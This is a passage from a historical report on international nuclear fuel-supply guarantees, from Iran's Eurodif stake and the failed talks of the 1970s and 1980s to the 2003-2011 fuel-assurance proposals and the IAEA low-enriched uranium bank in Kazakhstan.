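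Iran joined Eurodif in 1975, after Sweden gave up its 10% share. It held the stake through Sofidif, which was 40% Iranian and 60% French and owned 25% of Eurodif. The shah's government also lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment, according to a French court's account in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. In return, Iran could buy a tenth of the enriched uranium. A tenth of the 8 million SWU a year that Eurodif supplied in the 2000s would have fuelled about eight large reactors. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. It would also have held 20% of Coredif, a company set up to study a second plant, according to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

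Iran never received any of the fuel. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes how the new government cancelled the agreement after the 1979 revolution because Ayatollah Khomeini at first had no interest in nuclear power. Iran stopped its payments and asked for the loan back with interest, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. By 1987 France had agreed to repay $330 million and both governments had agreed to arbitration, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987).

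By then Iran was changing its mind about nuclear power. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reported, citing French newspapers, that when the foreign ministers met in Paris in July 1991 to sign a settlement, Iran's minister unexpectedly asked for enriched uranium. The signing fell through. The two sides settled at the end of the year. Iran recovered $1.6 billion in all, but France refused to deliver fuel, arguing that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its indirect share, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later confirmed that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to the uranium.

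Iranian officials have since defended Iran's own enrichment programme by citing Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. The history only partly supports them. Iran cancelled first, and it got its money back with interest. But from 1991 it was a shareholder in an enrichment company that would not enrich uranium for it, and the decision rested with the government of France, where the plant was located.

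### Sharing output without sharing know-how

Eurodif kept its enrichment technology secret from Iran, a partner that later wanted it badly. Iran instead obtained centrifuge technology that had leaked from Urenco, in which it had no share. This is good evidence for giving partners fuel and profits but no designs, although the comparison is not entirely fair to Urenco. Centrifuges are small and can be built in secret and in large numbers, so their design was more useful to a country like Pakistan than stolen drawings of a diffusion plant would have been. If Eurodif had used centrifuges, France would have had to guard the designs from its own contractors too.

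Khan could have stolen Dutch designs from a purely Dutch company, so sharing between governments did not by itself cause the leak either. But the partnership brought German documents to the Netherlands, where he could read them, so one careless employer could expose two countries' work. The risk depends less on the number of owners than on how many people and firms handle the designs and how well the weakest of them protects the information.

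Secrecy prevents the partners from judging for themselves whether the plant needs new technology, as Arms Control Today points out, and from continuing production elsewhere if the host cuts them off. Belgium, Italy and Spain could accept this because they were on good terms with France. For a country that might quarrel with the host, owning shares in the plant is weak protection. It would need something the host could not easily withhold, such as a stock of fuel in another country or an outside body with the power to order delivery, and Eurodif's arrangements gave Iran neither.

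### Four attempts at a wider agreement

The first broad attempt concerned plutonium. Between 1975 and 1977 the IAEA studied regional fuel-cycle centres, where neighbouring countries would share one reprocessing plant instead of each building its own. The study found that the idea was technically sound and that the larger scale would save money. But partners might acquire the technology, thieves might target the material, and the host government might obstruct the others. The United States had supported such centres, but its support weakened as some officials argued that they could themselves spread sensitive techniques. Khan left the Netherlands while the study was under way.

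President Carter took a harder line in 1977, giving up commercial reprocessing in the United States and asking other countries to do the same. France, West Germany, Japan and Britain refused. They planned to use plutonium in breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they consume. Some critics accused the United States, which had plenty of uranium and was behind in breeders, of protecting its commercial position. Carter therefore proposed an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in which 46 countries and five organisations examined the technical choices in eight working groups from 1977 to 1980.

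The Americans hoped the evaluation would show that plutonium fuel was dangerous and uneconomic, while many others wanted it to confirm their need for a secure supply. The evaluation concluded that no fuel cycle was inherently safer than the rest. It found that technical changes could do much to prevent theft but little to stop a government that wanted a bomb. Safeguards would help more, and shared plants and supply guarantees might help most, but the participants did not work out how either should operate. They recommended having few enrichment plants and adding capacity only when demand required it, with free access for developing countries. In the short term, the talks gave Canada and Euratom a respectable reason to postpone their quarrel.

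From 1978 to 1982, a separate group tried to design an international plutonium store under the IAEA. The agency's Statute already allowed it to hold surplus plutonium, but governments had to agree on when an owner could take it back. A country planning to fuel reactors with plutonium would want it returned on request, but a store that returned it so easily would add little to ordinary inspection. If the store could refuse, it would become another supplier with a veto. The group reached no consensus. GAO found that other countries also doubted how firmly the United States supported the plan.

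The IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply, created in June 1980, dealt most directly with the events of the 1970s. Its task was to make supply more predictable "in accordance with mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation". About 50 countries took part and agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. One working group drafted principles for nuclear trade, and another studied emergency and back-up mechanisms, for which Yugoslavia submitted an outline. In the spring of 1982 the committee saw "good prospects" for agreement on the principles, according to the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982). The committee stopped work in 1987 without reaching that agreement.

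Governments disagreed most about what would be "mutually acceptable". The IAEA's expert group concluded that all these efforts failed mainly because governments could not agree which non-proliferation commitments a country must make before it could benefit. Suppliers wanted to be able to stop deliveries if another country tested a nuclear device, as India had in 1974. Customers wanted a promise that suppliers would not change the conditions later, as Canada and the United States had just done. A guarantee that let suppliers stop deliveries in this way would not have reassured customers, and because decisions required consensus, neither side could outvote the other.

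### The fuel glut

Fuel had also become plentiful. Utilities were ordering far fewer reactors than planners had expected in 1974, while Urenco, Eurodif and the Soviet Union had added enrichment services to the market. By 1979 the Soviet Union was selling about 3 million SWU a year to Western Europe, and Voigt complained that it always priced its service 5% below the American one. In 1981 GAO expected a worldwide surplus by the mid-1980s.

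The surplus eased both sides' fears. A customer who disliked one supplier's terms could go to another, so it needed an international guarantee less. Cheap uranium also made breeders and reprocessing look less worthwhile, and the slowdown in new reactors meant fewer countries were likely to build the plants that worried Washington. Governments could therefore let the talks fail with little immediate harm.

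But more fuel did not restore trust in the suppliers' promises. GAO warned that foreign doubts about American reliability would remain even if the United States built more enrichment capacity, because customers were worried about its laws and licences. The surplus also did not stop Pakistan's secret enrichment programme. In 1987, the year the committee stopped work, a United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation also ended without agreed conclusions, after seven years of preparation.

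## Rival designs for guaranteed fuel supply, 2003 to 2011

Governments set aside the question of guaranteed fuel supply for most of the 1990s because fuel was plentiful. They took it up again after learning how far a country could get with enrichment in secret. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors first saw it in February 2003. In autumn 2003 the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya helped expose Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which had also supplied Iran. Iran said Natanz was for making reactor fuel, which the NPT allows.

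Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, responded in September 2003 by asking governments to consider allowing weapon-usable material in civil programmes only under multilateral control. In *The Economist* that October, he proposed putting all enrichment and reprocessing plants under multinational control, in a system open even to countries outside the NPT. In February 2004, President George W. Bush instead proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country without working plants. Some critics thought such refusals backfired, because Argentina, Australia, South Africa and South Korea all showed interest in fuel-cycle plants around this time, perhaps hoping to act before restrictions took hold. Meier's *The Growing Nuclear Fuel-Cycle Debate* reports that Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador to the IAEA, denied the connection, saying that many of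 these plans were years old.

Governments also expected a boom in nuclear power. Yudin (2009) reported in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that about 25 countries without reactors were considering or planning them. Any that also built enrichment plants would be within months of being able to build a bomb.

### What the expert group recommended

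In June 2004 ElBaradei appointed the expert group whose technical findings appear earlier in this history. Its members came from 26 countries, met over seven months and reported in February 2005. The IAEA's group suggested five steps, to be introduced gradually:

1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts and government backing, including offers to lease fuel and take it back after use.
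2. Create international supply guarantees, with the IAEA as guarantor or as administrator of a fuel bank.
3. Encourage owners to convert national plants into multinational ones voluntarily.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership, especially regional ones.
5. If nuclear power expanded greatly, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements, by region or continent.

The group thought participation should be voluntary but conditional. A country that accepted a supply guarantee would agree not to build or run enrichment or reprocessing plants, at least while its supply contract lasted, and would accept the Additional Protocol. The group also noted that any guarantee from the IAEA would need approval from the agency's 35-member board. Many of the governments that would have to give something up had seats on that board.

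### Twelve proposals

By 2008 there were twelve proposals. *Fuel for Thought* (Rauf and Vovchok, 2008), an article in the IAEA's magazine, lists them. They fall into a few types.

Four of the proposals relied on promises. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, suggested that if one enrichment company could not deliver for political reasons, the others should make up the shortfall in equal shares. Yudin points out that this would not protect customers if governments forbade their own companies to deliver. Six governments with large commercial enrichment plants (Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States) offered a looser version, in which the IAEA would help a customer that had lost its supply to find another supplier. Japan disliked dividing the world into suppliers and recipients, so it proposed that any country could register with the IAEA each year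 its spare capacity at any stage from uranium ore to finished fuel. Britain proposed "enrichment bonds", under which a supplier government would promise in advance not to block exports.

The United States offered to set aside a national reserve of LEU, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American group backed by the investor Warren Buffett, offered to help pay for one that the IAEA would own. Russia and Germany each proposed a shared enrichment plant, and Russia added a reserve of LEU next to its plant.

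Three more proposals would have reorganised the whole industry. Russia proposed a network of international centres for enrichment, reprocessing, training and research. Under the American Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a few advanced countries would have leased fuel to the rest and taken responsibility for the waste. The plan relied on reprocessing methods and reactors that did not yet exist commercially. Austria wanted every civil enrichment and reprocessing plant eventually to operate through one international body. The twelfth paper, from the European Union, only listed criteria for judging the others.

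The IAEA's staff arranged these ideas in three levels. A customer would rely first on the market, then on promises from other suppliers and their governments, and finally on a reserve. In practice, governments adopted the parts that a single supplier could provide, along with the IAEA's bank.

### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia keeps 120 tonnes of LEU, enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, as uranium hexafluoride near the Siberian city of Angarsk. The stock is enough to fill the core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor twice or refuel it about six times, so a country with ten such reactors could not refuel them all from it.

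Russia owns the uranium and pays for its storage and for the IAEA's safeguards on it. If a country's supply fails for reasons that are neither commercial nor technical, it can apply to the IAEA's director general, who checks that it qualifies and asks Russia to deliver. According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, the customer pays the market price in advance, and Russia carries the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. There the IAEA takes ownership, immediately passes it to the customer and pays Russia. The IAEA's board does not vote on each request. This matters to a country with powerful enemies, because a government that had cut off its fuel might sit on the board and lobby against a replacement.

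Even after the director general's decision, Russian carriers must bring the uranium out from thousands of kilometres inside Russia, so the reserve is least convincing to a country that fears Russia itself. The customer must also find a company to turn the hexafluoride into fuel assemblies. Harvey (2010), in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, notes that the Russian proposal did not cover this step, or any further enrichment or dilution that a particular reactor might need.

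### Shares without centrifuges

The International Uranium Enrichment Centre, also at Angarsk, is a separate business that needed no approval from the IAEA's board. It grew out of a Russian offer in 2005 to let Iran share ownership of an enrichment plant in Russia. When that fell through, Russia offered shared ownership to other countries. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the centre in 2007. Kazakhstan took 10% of the shares, and Ukraine later bought another 10%. Russia will sell more of its shares to newcomers but will keep at least 51%.

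The centre had no centrifuges of its own, so it bought enrichment from the Russian plant next door and sold it, giving its shareholders priority. Shareholders received enriched uranium or a share of the profits but were not allowed access to the technology. As with Eurodif, this arrangement protected against leaks but left shareholders dependent on the host government.

Russia asked more of countries joining its Angarsk centre than the reserve required. *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!* (Loukianova, 2008) reported that Armenia and Kazakhstan had both promised not to develop enrichment at home. Armenia was persuaded only partly by the shares. Russia also offered it a joint uranium-mining venture and help with safety at its existing nuclear plant, and said it was ready to build a new one. Loukianova asked whether the centre mattered much if Iran was not in it.

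### Britain's promise not to interrupt

Britain's scheme, renamed the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, relies on a guaranteed export licence rather than a stock of uranium. The IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) contains a model agreement between a supplier government, a customer government and the agency, to be attached to a single supply contract. Once the agency's director general confirms that the customer is eligible, the supplier government must promptly issue an export licence, and it may not revoke or suspend that licence for any reason outside the agreement. If the director general can no longer confirm eligibility, the licence is suspended automatically, and the supplier may ask for its uranium back.

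This is narrower than a promise to replace fuel that someone else has withheld. It loosely binds the customer's existing supplier, which may still stop exports when its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it. The model does not fix those standards at signature. The 1978 American law that added new conditions to fuel already under contract was also a published standard, so a government could do roughly what the United States did then without breaking the agreement.

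The customer's obligations also outlast the supplier's. The supplier commits for three years at most, although a reactor runs for decades. After that, the customer still may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess the spent fuel or pass either to another country without the supplier's consent. No court can enforce the agreement. Harvey argues in *From Theory to Reality* that it still has some value, because a supplier that refused a customer the IAEA had just certified would find it hard to deny that its motives were political.

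### The American reserve

In September 2005 the United States promised to dilute about 17 tonnes of surplus military HEU into LEU for reactor fuel, which it offered to countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. The Department of Energy opened the reserve in August 2011 as the American Assured Fuel Supply, with about 230 tonnes of LEU, nearly twice as much as Russia's reserve.

The American government decides who may buy from the reserve. Schulte told Meier that American law requires national control of such material, and conceded that this might not reassure every country. Buyers must also accept the usual American consent rights. The reserve gives countries on good terms with Washington a large back-up supply, but it doesn't help a country that fears an American embargo, because the government imposing the embargo would also hold the reserve.

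### Germany's plant on international ground

Germany proposed the most ambitious scheme that reached a detailed design. A country without enrichment would let the IAEA administer part of its territory. A group of governments would invite their companies to build and run a commercial enrichment plant there. The companies would buy sealed centrifuges from an existing manufacturer, which would keep the designs secret. The IAEA would act as nuclear regulator, issue licences and control exports. Its director general would release uranium to any customer that met criteria the board had set in advance.

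The German plan addressed the weakness of Eurodif and Angarsk by giving the host government no legal power to withhold the output. The host could still have seized the plant with its army, as the planners of 1946 had feared, but it would have struggled to maintain the sealed machines. Germany also needed to find a stable country willing to give up control of land, and investors willing to fund a new competitor in a market with spare capacity. The agency would have had to take on work it had never done. In 2011 Harvey called approval a distant prospect, and nobody has built the plant.

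| Scheme | Holder | Trigger | Decision-maker | Eligible countries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angarsk reserve | Russia | A cut-off that is neither commercial nor technical | IAEA director general | IAEA members without nuclear weapons that have full safeguards and no safeguards dispute before the board | Russia must still deliver the uranium |
| Angarsk enrichment centre | A company with a Russian majority | None; it makes ordinary sales | The company and the Russian government | Countries that meet their NPT obligations and do not enrich at home | The host controls the plant and the know-how |
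| British guarantee | The supplier, under an existing contract | A political threat to that contract | Supplier government, once the director general confirms eligibility | NPT members that pass similar safeguards tests | The supplier can change its export rules |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | The US government | A supply disruption | The US government | Countries that meet American export conditions | No protection against an American embargo |
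| German plan (not built) | A multinational company on IAEA-administered land | None for ordinary sales; a political cut-off for its buffer stock | IAEA director general, under the board's criteria | NPT members that meet their obligations | A host had to give up control of territory |

As of 2026, no country is publicly known to have drawn on the Russian or American reserve or invoked the British guarantee. Armenia and Ukraine became shareholders in the enrichment centre, but in 2022 Russia, its majority owner, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion gave other governments strong reason to doubt that Russia would keep politics out of the fuel trade.

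### The right to enrich

Nearly all the proposals came from countries that sold nuclear fuel or hoped to. Many of the intended customers suspected that a supply guarantee would later become a reason to deny them enrichment. South Africa's energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, warned against "another kind of cartel" and said that restrictions on peaceful nuclear work would upset the bargain in the NPT. Iran's vice president accused developed countries of seeking a monopoly. Malaysia was more open and said that a fair scheme could be cheaper for countries planning only a few reactors.

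The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, took up the objection and rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear work because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". Developing countries on the board, reportedly led by India, used similar words when they stalled talks on the fuel-bank plans in June 2009, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009).

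They had read the sponsors' motives correctly. Harvey acknowledges that the countries promoting fuel banks mainly wanted fewer national enrichment plants, and hoped to draw governments away from enrichment because they could not forbid it. The early texts were open about this. The American offer of 2005 was for countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and the industry's 2006 plan required a commitment to do so. The six governments did not ask anyone to renounce a right, but they excluded countries pursuing these activities and required the Additional Protocol.

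Later proposals dropped these conditions one by one. In September 2007 the United States opened its Global Nuclear Energy Partnership to countries that had not renounced anything. Russia's reserve required neither renunciation nor the Additional Protocol, and the board's resolution on it affirmed that NPT rights would "in no way be affected". The 2010 plan for the IAEA's own bank went further, stating that a country could receive LEU and still establish or expand a national fuel cycle. Britain had originally required the Additional Protocol too, but dropped that requirement from the version it put to the board. Harvey thinks it did so because the protocol was optional, countries such as Egypt resented pressure to sign it, and the two reserves had already gone ahead without requiring it.

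### Three board decisions

The board usually works by consensus and does not publish its votes. Diplomats and press reports supplied the figures for the first two decisions:

- On 27 November 2009 the board approved the Russian reserve by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against.
- On 3 December 2010 it approved the IAEA-owned bank by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions.
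- In March 2011 it approved the British guarantee.

Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that none of the eight countries that voted no in 2009 voted yes the second time. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the board. The sponsors had also prepared better for the second vote. The United States lobbied hard, and some governments had disliked being rushed into the 2009 vote. India moved from abstaining to voting yes, explaining that it wanted to take part as a supplier. It could not have bought from the bank because it did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants.

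The British proposal had a narrower group of named backers: Norway, Russia, the United States and the members of the European Union. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which had sponsored the 2010 resolution, were not among them.

### What the concessions cost

Dropping the Additional Protocol requirement probably made little difference. Harvey found in 2010 that virtually every eligible country then building a nuclear power plant had already adopted the protocol. Dropping the renunciation requirement mattered more, because a country can now build enrichment plants while holding a guarantee of foreign fuel. It needs permission to further enrich the uranium it receives, but the remaining restrictions do not apply to uranium from its own mines.

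But a stricter scheme might have attracted no members. Yudin argues that a country able to meet every condition could buy all the fuel it wanted on the open market, so the conditions had to be loose enough to attract less virtuous customers. Harvey adds that the purpose was to make countries feel safe buying fuel abroad, and that the scheme could reassure more countries if more of them qualified. On this reasoning, the sponsors gave up a legal commitment they were unlikely to get, but could still try to persuade countries.

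That chance was small from the start. A country with a safeguards case before the board is ineligible, which excluded Iran, whose programme had revived the idea. A supply guarantee also does not satisfy a government that wants prestige or a bomb, so it could only sway governments with clean records that might build a plant purely because they fear a cut-off. Meier reports the suspicion that the schemes had no real problem to solve, since suppliers had rarely interrupted deliveries and countries that built bombs had mostly used dedicated military plants.

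Yudin thinks that customers would respond better to a share in ownership and profits, or to a supplier that removed their spent fuel. Removing spent fuel would solve a problem that every reactor owner has, but Iran kept enriching uranium even after Russia agreed to take back the spent fuel from its Bushehr reactor.

At least one government, the United Arab Emirates, gave up enrichment in these years. In January 2009, while planning its first reactors, it promised to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. It also gave $10 million towards the IAEA's bank and voted for it, so it evidently saw some use in a reserve. But it made its binding promise to a single supplier, in a deal that opened the way to American nuclear trade. The sponsors of a reserve have much less to offer in return for such a promise, because a country may never need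 the reserve.

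## How the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan was built and how it works

The IAEA fuel bank began with a private offer. In September 2006 Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), told a meeting in Vienna that NTI would give $50 million towards a stock of LEU owned by the agency. Warren Buffett, an NTI adviser, provided the money. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and the agency received the last delivery of uranium for it in 2019.

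According to the IAEA, the offer would stand only if, within two years, the agency approved the reserve and governments added $100 million or LEU of the same value. NTI left the location, structure and rules of access to the agency and its members. Nunn had in mind countries that bought their fuel abroad and had no enrichment plants, but the board did not later restrict the reserve to such countries.

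Governments missed the deadline. Kuwait's pledge completed the $100 million in 2009, and the board voted more than four years after the offer. NTI, which had kept its money available, announced in *A "Breakthrough" in Global Cooperation to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* that the vote fulfilled the conditions.

| Donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| NTI, with Buffett's money | $50 million |
| United States | $49.5 million |
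| European Union | Up to €25 million (about $32 million when pledged) |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | The site and most of the cost of storage |

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, later put the EU's share at just over €24 million in *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational* (2019). The total is usually given as $150 million.

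Accounts differ on how long this money was meant to last. China Daily's *IAEA to establish first nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2015) reported that it would pay to set up the bank and run it for ten years. The IAEA (2019) gave 20 years of operation, and Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, an article for the agency, reported that it would cover costs until 2036. The later figures are more reliable because they come from the agency itself and roughly agree. The agreement with Kazakhstan runs in ten-year terms from January 2017, so the 2015 estimate probably corresponds to one term and the later ones to two.

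Low uranium prices may explain the change. In 2015 Rauf expected the uranium, its cylinders and their transport packaging to cost at least $130 million. The stock cost about €55 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). The bank also costs little to run. In 2024 it spent €674,000 and earned €643,000 on its investments, so its money could last well beyond 2036 if interest rates don't fall much.

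### An agency store on Kazakh soil

Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, offered a site at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the eastern city of Ust-Kamenogorsk. The plant had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. Hosting the bank was legally difficult because the agency would own fuel in a country whose courts, police and parliament it did not control. Negotiations took nearly three and a half years, which Rauf blames on inexperience on both sides and on the agency's demands. The parties signed the agreement in August 2015, and it came into force on 31 January 2017.

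The agreement, in Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), makes the IAEA the legal owner of the uranium. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or expropriate it, whether by court order, government decision or new law. Kazakhstan also promises not to obstruct shipments and exempts the agency's property from export bans. These last two commitments matter most, because a host that could stop exports could delay any delivery.

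Kazakh officials and plant staff may access the uranium without the Director General's consent for only three purposes: inspections by the national regulator, work the operator is contracted to do, and emergencies. The operator must log and report each visit. The IAEA can fit its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment. Its staff have access at all times, although Kazakhstan may send someone to accompany them.

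The IAEA did not want to run a nuclear site itself, so Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security, licenses the operator and provides the guards. The agency pays for the uranium, the equipment, its own staff and the shipping, plus rent of one euro a year. Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating and local staff. Three IAEA staff members and three outside experts later reviewed the site, and Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* reports that they concluded the operator had taken the necessary safety measures.

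The agreement renews automatically every ten years unless one party gives a year's notice. If it expires, the agency must pay to move the bank to another country, but Kazakhstan must pay if the agency ends the agreement because Kazakhstan broke it. Three arbitrators settle any dispute the parties cannot resolve themselves.

None of this would stop an army from seizing the fuel. The consultants of 1946 faced the same problem and wanted to spread the Authority's plants among many countries, whereas the IAEA has a single store. But the danger is smaller here, because a country that has renounced enrichment, as Kazakhstan has, would gain little by seizing LEU.

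### Transit and liability

Kazakhstan has no ocean port, and the rail route to the nearest one, St Petersburg, runs for several thousand kilometres, mostly through Russia. If Russia could block its shipments, the fuel bank would be little better than the Russian reserve at Angarsk. In June 2015 the agency and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, signed a transit agreement covering shipments in both directions. Russia agreed not to interfere with, restrict or tax the agency's uranium. The board approved this agreement together with the Kazakh one, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*.

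The agency also signed a transit agreement with China, which gives it a second route for shipping fuel out if Russia does not keep its commitment. The Chinese route is untested, because both deliveries to the bank came from or through Russia and no country has yet withdrawn any fuel.

Liability for accidents was another problem. Rauf warned that the agency could not adequately cover it or defend itself against private claims. An international convention makes the operator of the store responsible for nuclear damage, and the host agreement gives that role to the Ulba plant's operator. Kazakhstan must keep applying these rules to the bank even if it leaves the convention. It also promises to cover any claims against the agency that arise from mistakes by Kazakhstan or the operator.

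Rauf wanted the agency to take ownership of the uranium only when it reached Ulba, as many power companies do when fuel reaches their sites, so that the supplier would bear the risks of transport. A customer of the bank would likewise take over the uranium at Ulba. The agency's model supply agreement does make the customer liable once the uranium leaves the bank. But the agency had its own contracts with a Russian and a Kazakh transport company for the incoming French shipment, so it may have taken on more responsibility for the journey than Rauf thought wise.

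### The dispute over consent rights

The most serious obstacle was that suppliers' consent rights, or "flags", stay with uranium when it changes hands, and could have prevented the agency from handing over fuel it had bought. If the agency bought LEU from a country that kept a veto over transfers, and that country later cut off a customer's fuel, the agency would need the same government's permission to supply that customer from the bank. The agency could not then honestly promise delivery to anyone.

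In 2009 ElBaradei proposed that the agency avoid the problem by holding an open tender and buying only from vendors willing to sell without conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier governments then argued that the agency would have to respect the obligations attached to the uranium, including asking for consent before each delivery. The agency's staff refused to accept this. They could cite Russia, which had already authorised the agency to pass on LEU from Angarsk to any country that met the agreed criteria.

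Under the model supply agreement the board approved, the fuel is subject to whatever conditions the agency needs to meet its obligations to the countries where the uranium originated or was processed. A supplier could read this clause as preserving its veto. But Rauf, who coordinated the agency's work on the bank until 2012, cites an internal note from that February. According to the note, the staff would interpret any supplier's conditions in line with the IAEA Statute, and the LEU would go to any country that the Director General found eligible.

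That interpretation has a good legal basis, because the Statute does not let a supplier choose which project receives its material. But an internal note does not bind any supplier government. The agency is better protected if it refuses uranium over which a government keeps rights, which is why Rauf insisted in 2015 that suppliers must give up any right of prior consent. The uranium the bank later bought from Kazakhstan was mined there and enriched at a Russian plant, so two governments could have claimed rights over it. If the agency kept to its rule when it signed the contracts, neither can now block a delivery.

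The fuel still comes with conditions, but the agency sets them. Rauf considers them stricter and more comprehensive than any country's export controls. A customer therefore gains no extra freedom to reprocess or resell the fuel, but it has some protection against a supplier using consent as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

### Buying the uranium

The agency had never made a purchase this large, and in 2011 its external auditor warned that the project carried high risks. Rauf thought it safest to buy directly from governments, because companies, traders and brokers might sell uranium that had unpaid debts or supplier countries' conditions attached. He also worried about corruption. The agency held an open tender instead, and in 2018 it signed contracts with Orano of France and Kazatomprom of Kazakhstan. Both are mainly state-owned, which probably reduced the risks that worried Rauf.

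Orano's uranium travelled 7,400 km in 32 cylinders by truck, ship and train, taking more than four weeks (IAEA, 2020). The bank formally opened when this shipment arrived on 17 October 2019. Kazatomprom delivered another 28 cylinders by train from Russia, and the IAEA finished checking them on 10 December.

Rauf also criticized how the agency ran the project. When the board approved the bank, it asked the Director General for a detailed financial and administrative plan and said it would give direction on governance. Rauf wrote in 2015 that the staff did not seem to have produced detailed plans, and that they answered questions about the purchase by citing the confidentiality of procurement. He blamed the board for not overseeing the project and the donors for not demanding information about tens of millions of taxpayers' dollars. In his view, GAO had largely missed the problem when it examined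 the agency's work in 2013. He suggested that the donors might commission an independent audit.

These criticisms come from a former manager of the project, who knew it well but was judging his successors. He was right about the delay. The agency originally planned to open the bank by the end of 2014 but opened it almost five years later. His fears about money look less justified, since the uranium cost less than half what he expected, though largely because the market was weak. The agency has also become more open, and its accounts now include the quantity of uranium at each enrichment level and the price per kilogram. Its external auditor gave the 2024 accounts a clean opinion, but that opinion covers the whole agency and does not show whether the bank's managers used their years of preparation well.

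### What the sixty cylinders hold

The bank's size is usually given as 90 tonnes, but published descriptions differ on whether this is the weight of the uranium hexafluoride or only of the uranium in it. An IAEA web page describes the stock as 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. The IAEA's accounts list 63,128 kg of uranium enriched to 4.95% and 27,055 kg enriched to 1.6%, a total of 90.2 tonnes of uranium. Uranium makes up about 68% of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so by the accounts' figures the compound must weigh about 133 tonnes.

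The shipping figures confirm that the bank's "90 tonnes" of LEU is the weight of the uranium alone, not of the uranium hexafluoride. The agency reported that the 32 French cylinders weighed more than 90 tonnes in total, including 48 tonnes of LEU. If the 48 tonnes are uranium, the hexafluoride weighs 71 tonnes and the empty cylinders, at about 0.64 tonnes each, add 20 tonnes, for a total of 91. If the 48 tonnes were hexafluoride, the full cylinders would have weighed only about 68 tonnes. The bank's 60 cylinders therefore hold about 1.5 tonnes of uranium each, with 42 cylinders at the higher enrichment and 18 at the lower.

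Estimates of how much fuel this makes vary as well. Jawerth writes that the stock would typically fill the core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor once or refuel it three times. When the agency announced the first delivery, it equated those 32 cylinders with one reload, and at that rate the whole bank would hold fewer than two reloads. Such estimates are rough. Russia's reserve at Angarsk is only a third larger, but it is usually said to be enough for two full cores.

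The number of reloads the bank can supply depends on the enrichment the reactor needs. Most reactors cannot use 1.6% uranium on its own for an ordinary reload, but a fuel plant can blend it with the richer material. Mixing the entire stock would give 90 tonnes at about 3.9%, enough for three reloads of 30 tonnes each. A reactor that needs 4.95% could use only the 63 tonnes at that level, a little over two reloads of the size in the example below. The bank can refuel one large reactor two or three times, or help two or three countries once each. Rauf estimated that the market supplies more than 380 reloads a year, so withdrawing the whole stock would hardly affect prices.

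The agency must have the cylinders recertified at set intervals, or it could not lawfully ship them when a customer asked.

### How a country gets the fuel

The release procedure keeps the board out of individual decisions, as at Angarsk. The IAEA publishes the criteria, and the host and model supply agreements fill in most of the other steps:

1. A country loses its supply of LEU for a power plant because of exceptional circumstances. It first has to try the market, other governments and any other source.
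2. It applies to the agency. The Director General checks that the country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, that the agency's latest safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and that the board is not considering any safeguards issue concerning it. The Director General keeps the board informed but does not need its vote.
3. The country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of replacing the uranium.
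4. The agency notifies Kazakhstan of the export. It must do so at least 90 days in advance, and give the route and means of transport at least 30 days in advance.
5. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders, and the customer takes responsibility for them as they leave the bank.
6. A train takes them towards a plant that can make the fuel, and the agency uses the payment to buy new stock.

The test in the first step is broader than the one for Russia's reserve, which excludes commercial and technical failures. A country could in principle apply to the IAEA's bank after an accident at an enrichment plant if nobody else could supply it, but in practice other enrichment companies probably would. The test in the second step is fairly easy for most countries to pass, because it requires only a finding about declared material, not the Additional Protocol. A hostile majority on the board could not vote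 down a request, but it would have some indirect power because it could keep a safeguards issue open.

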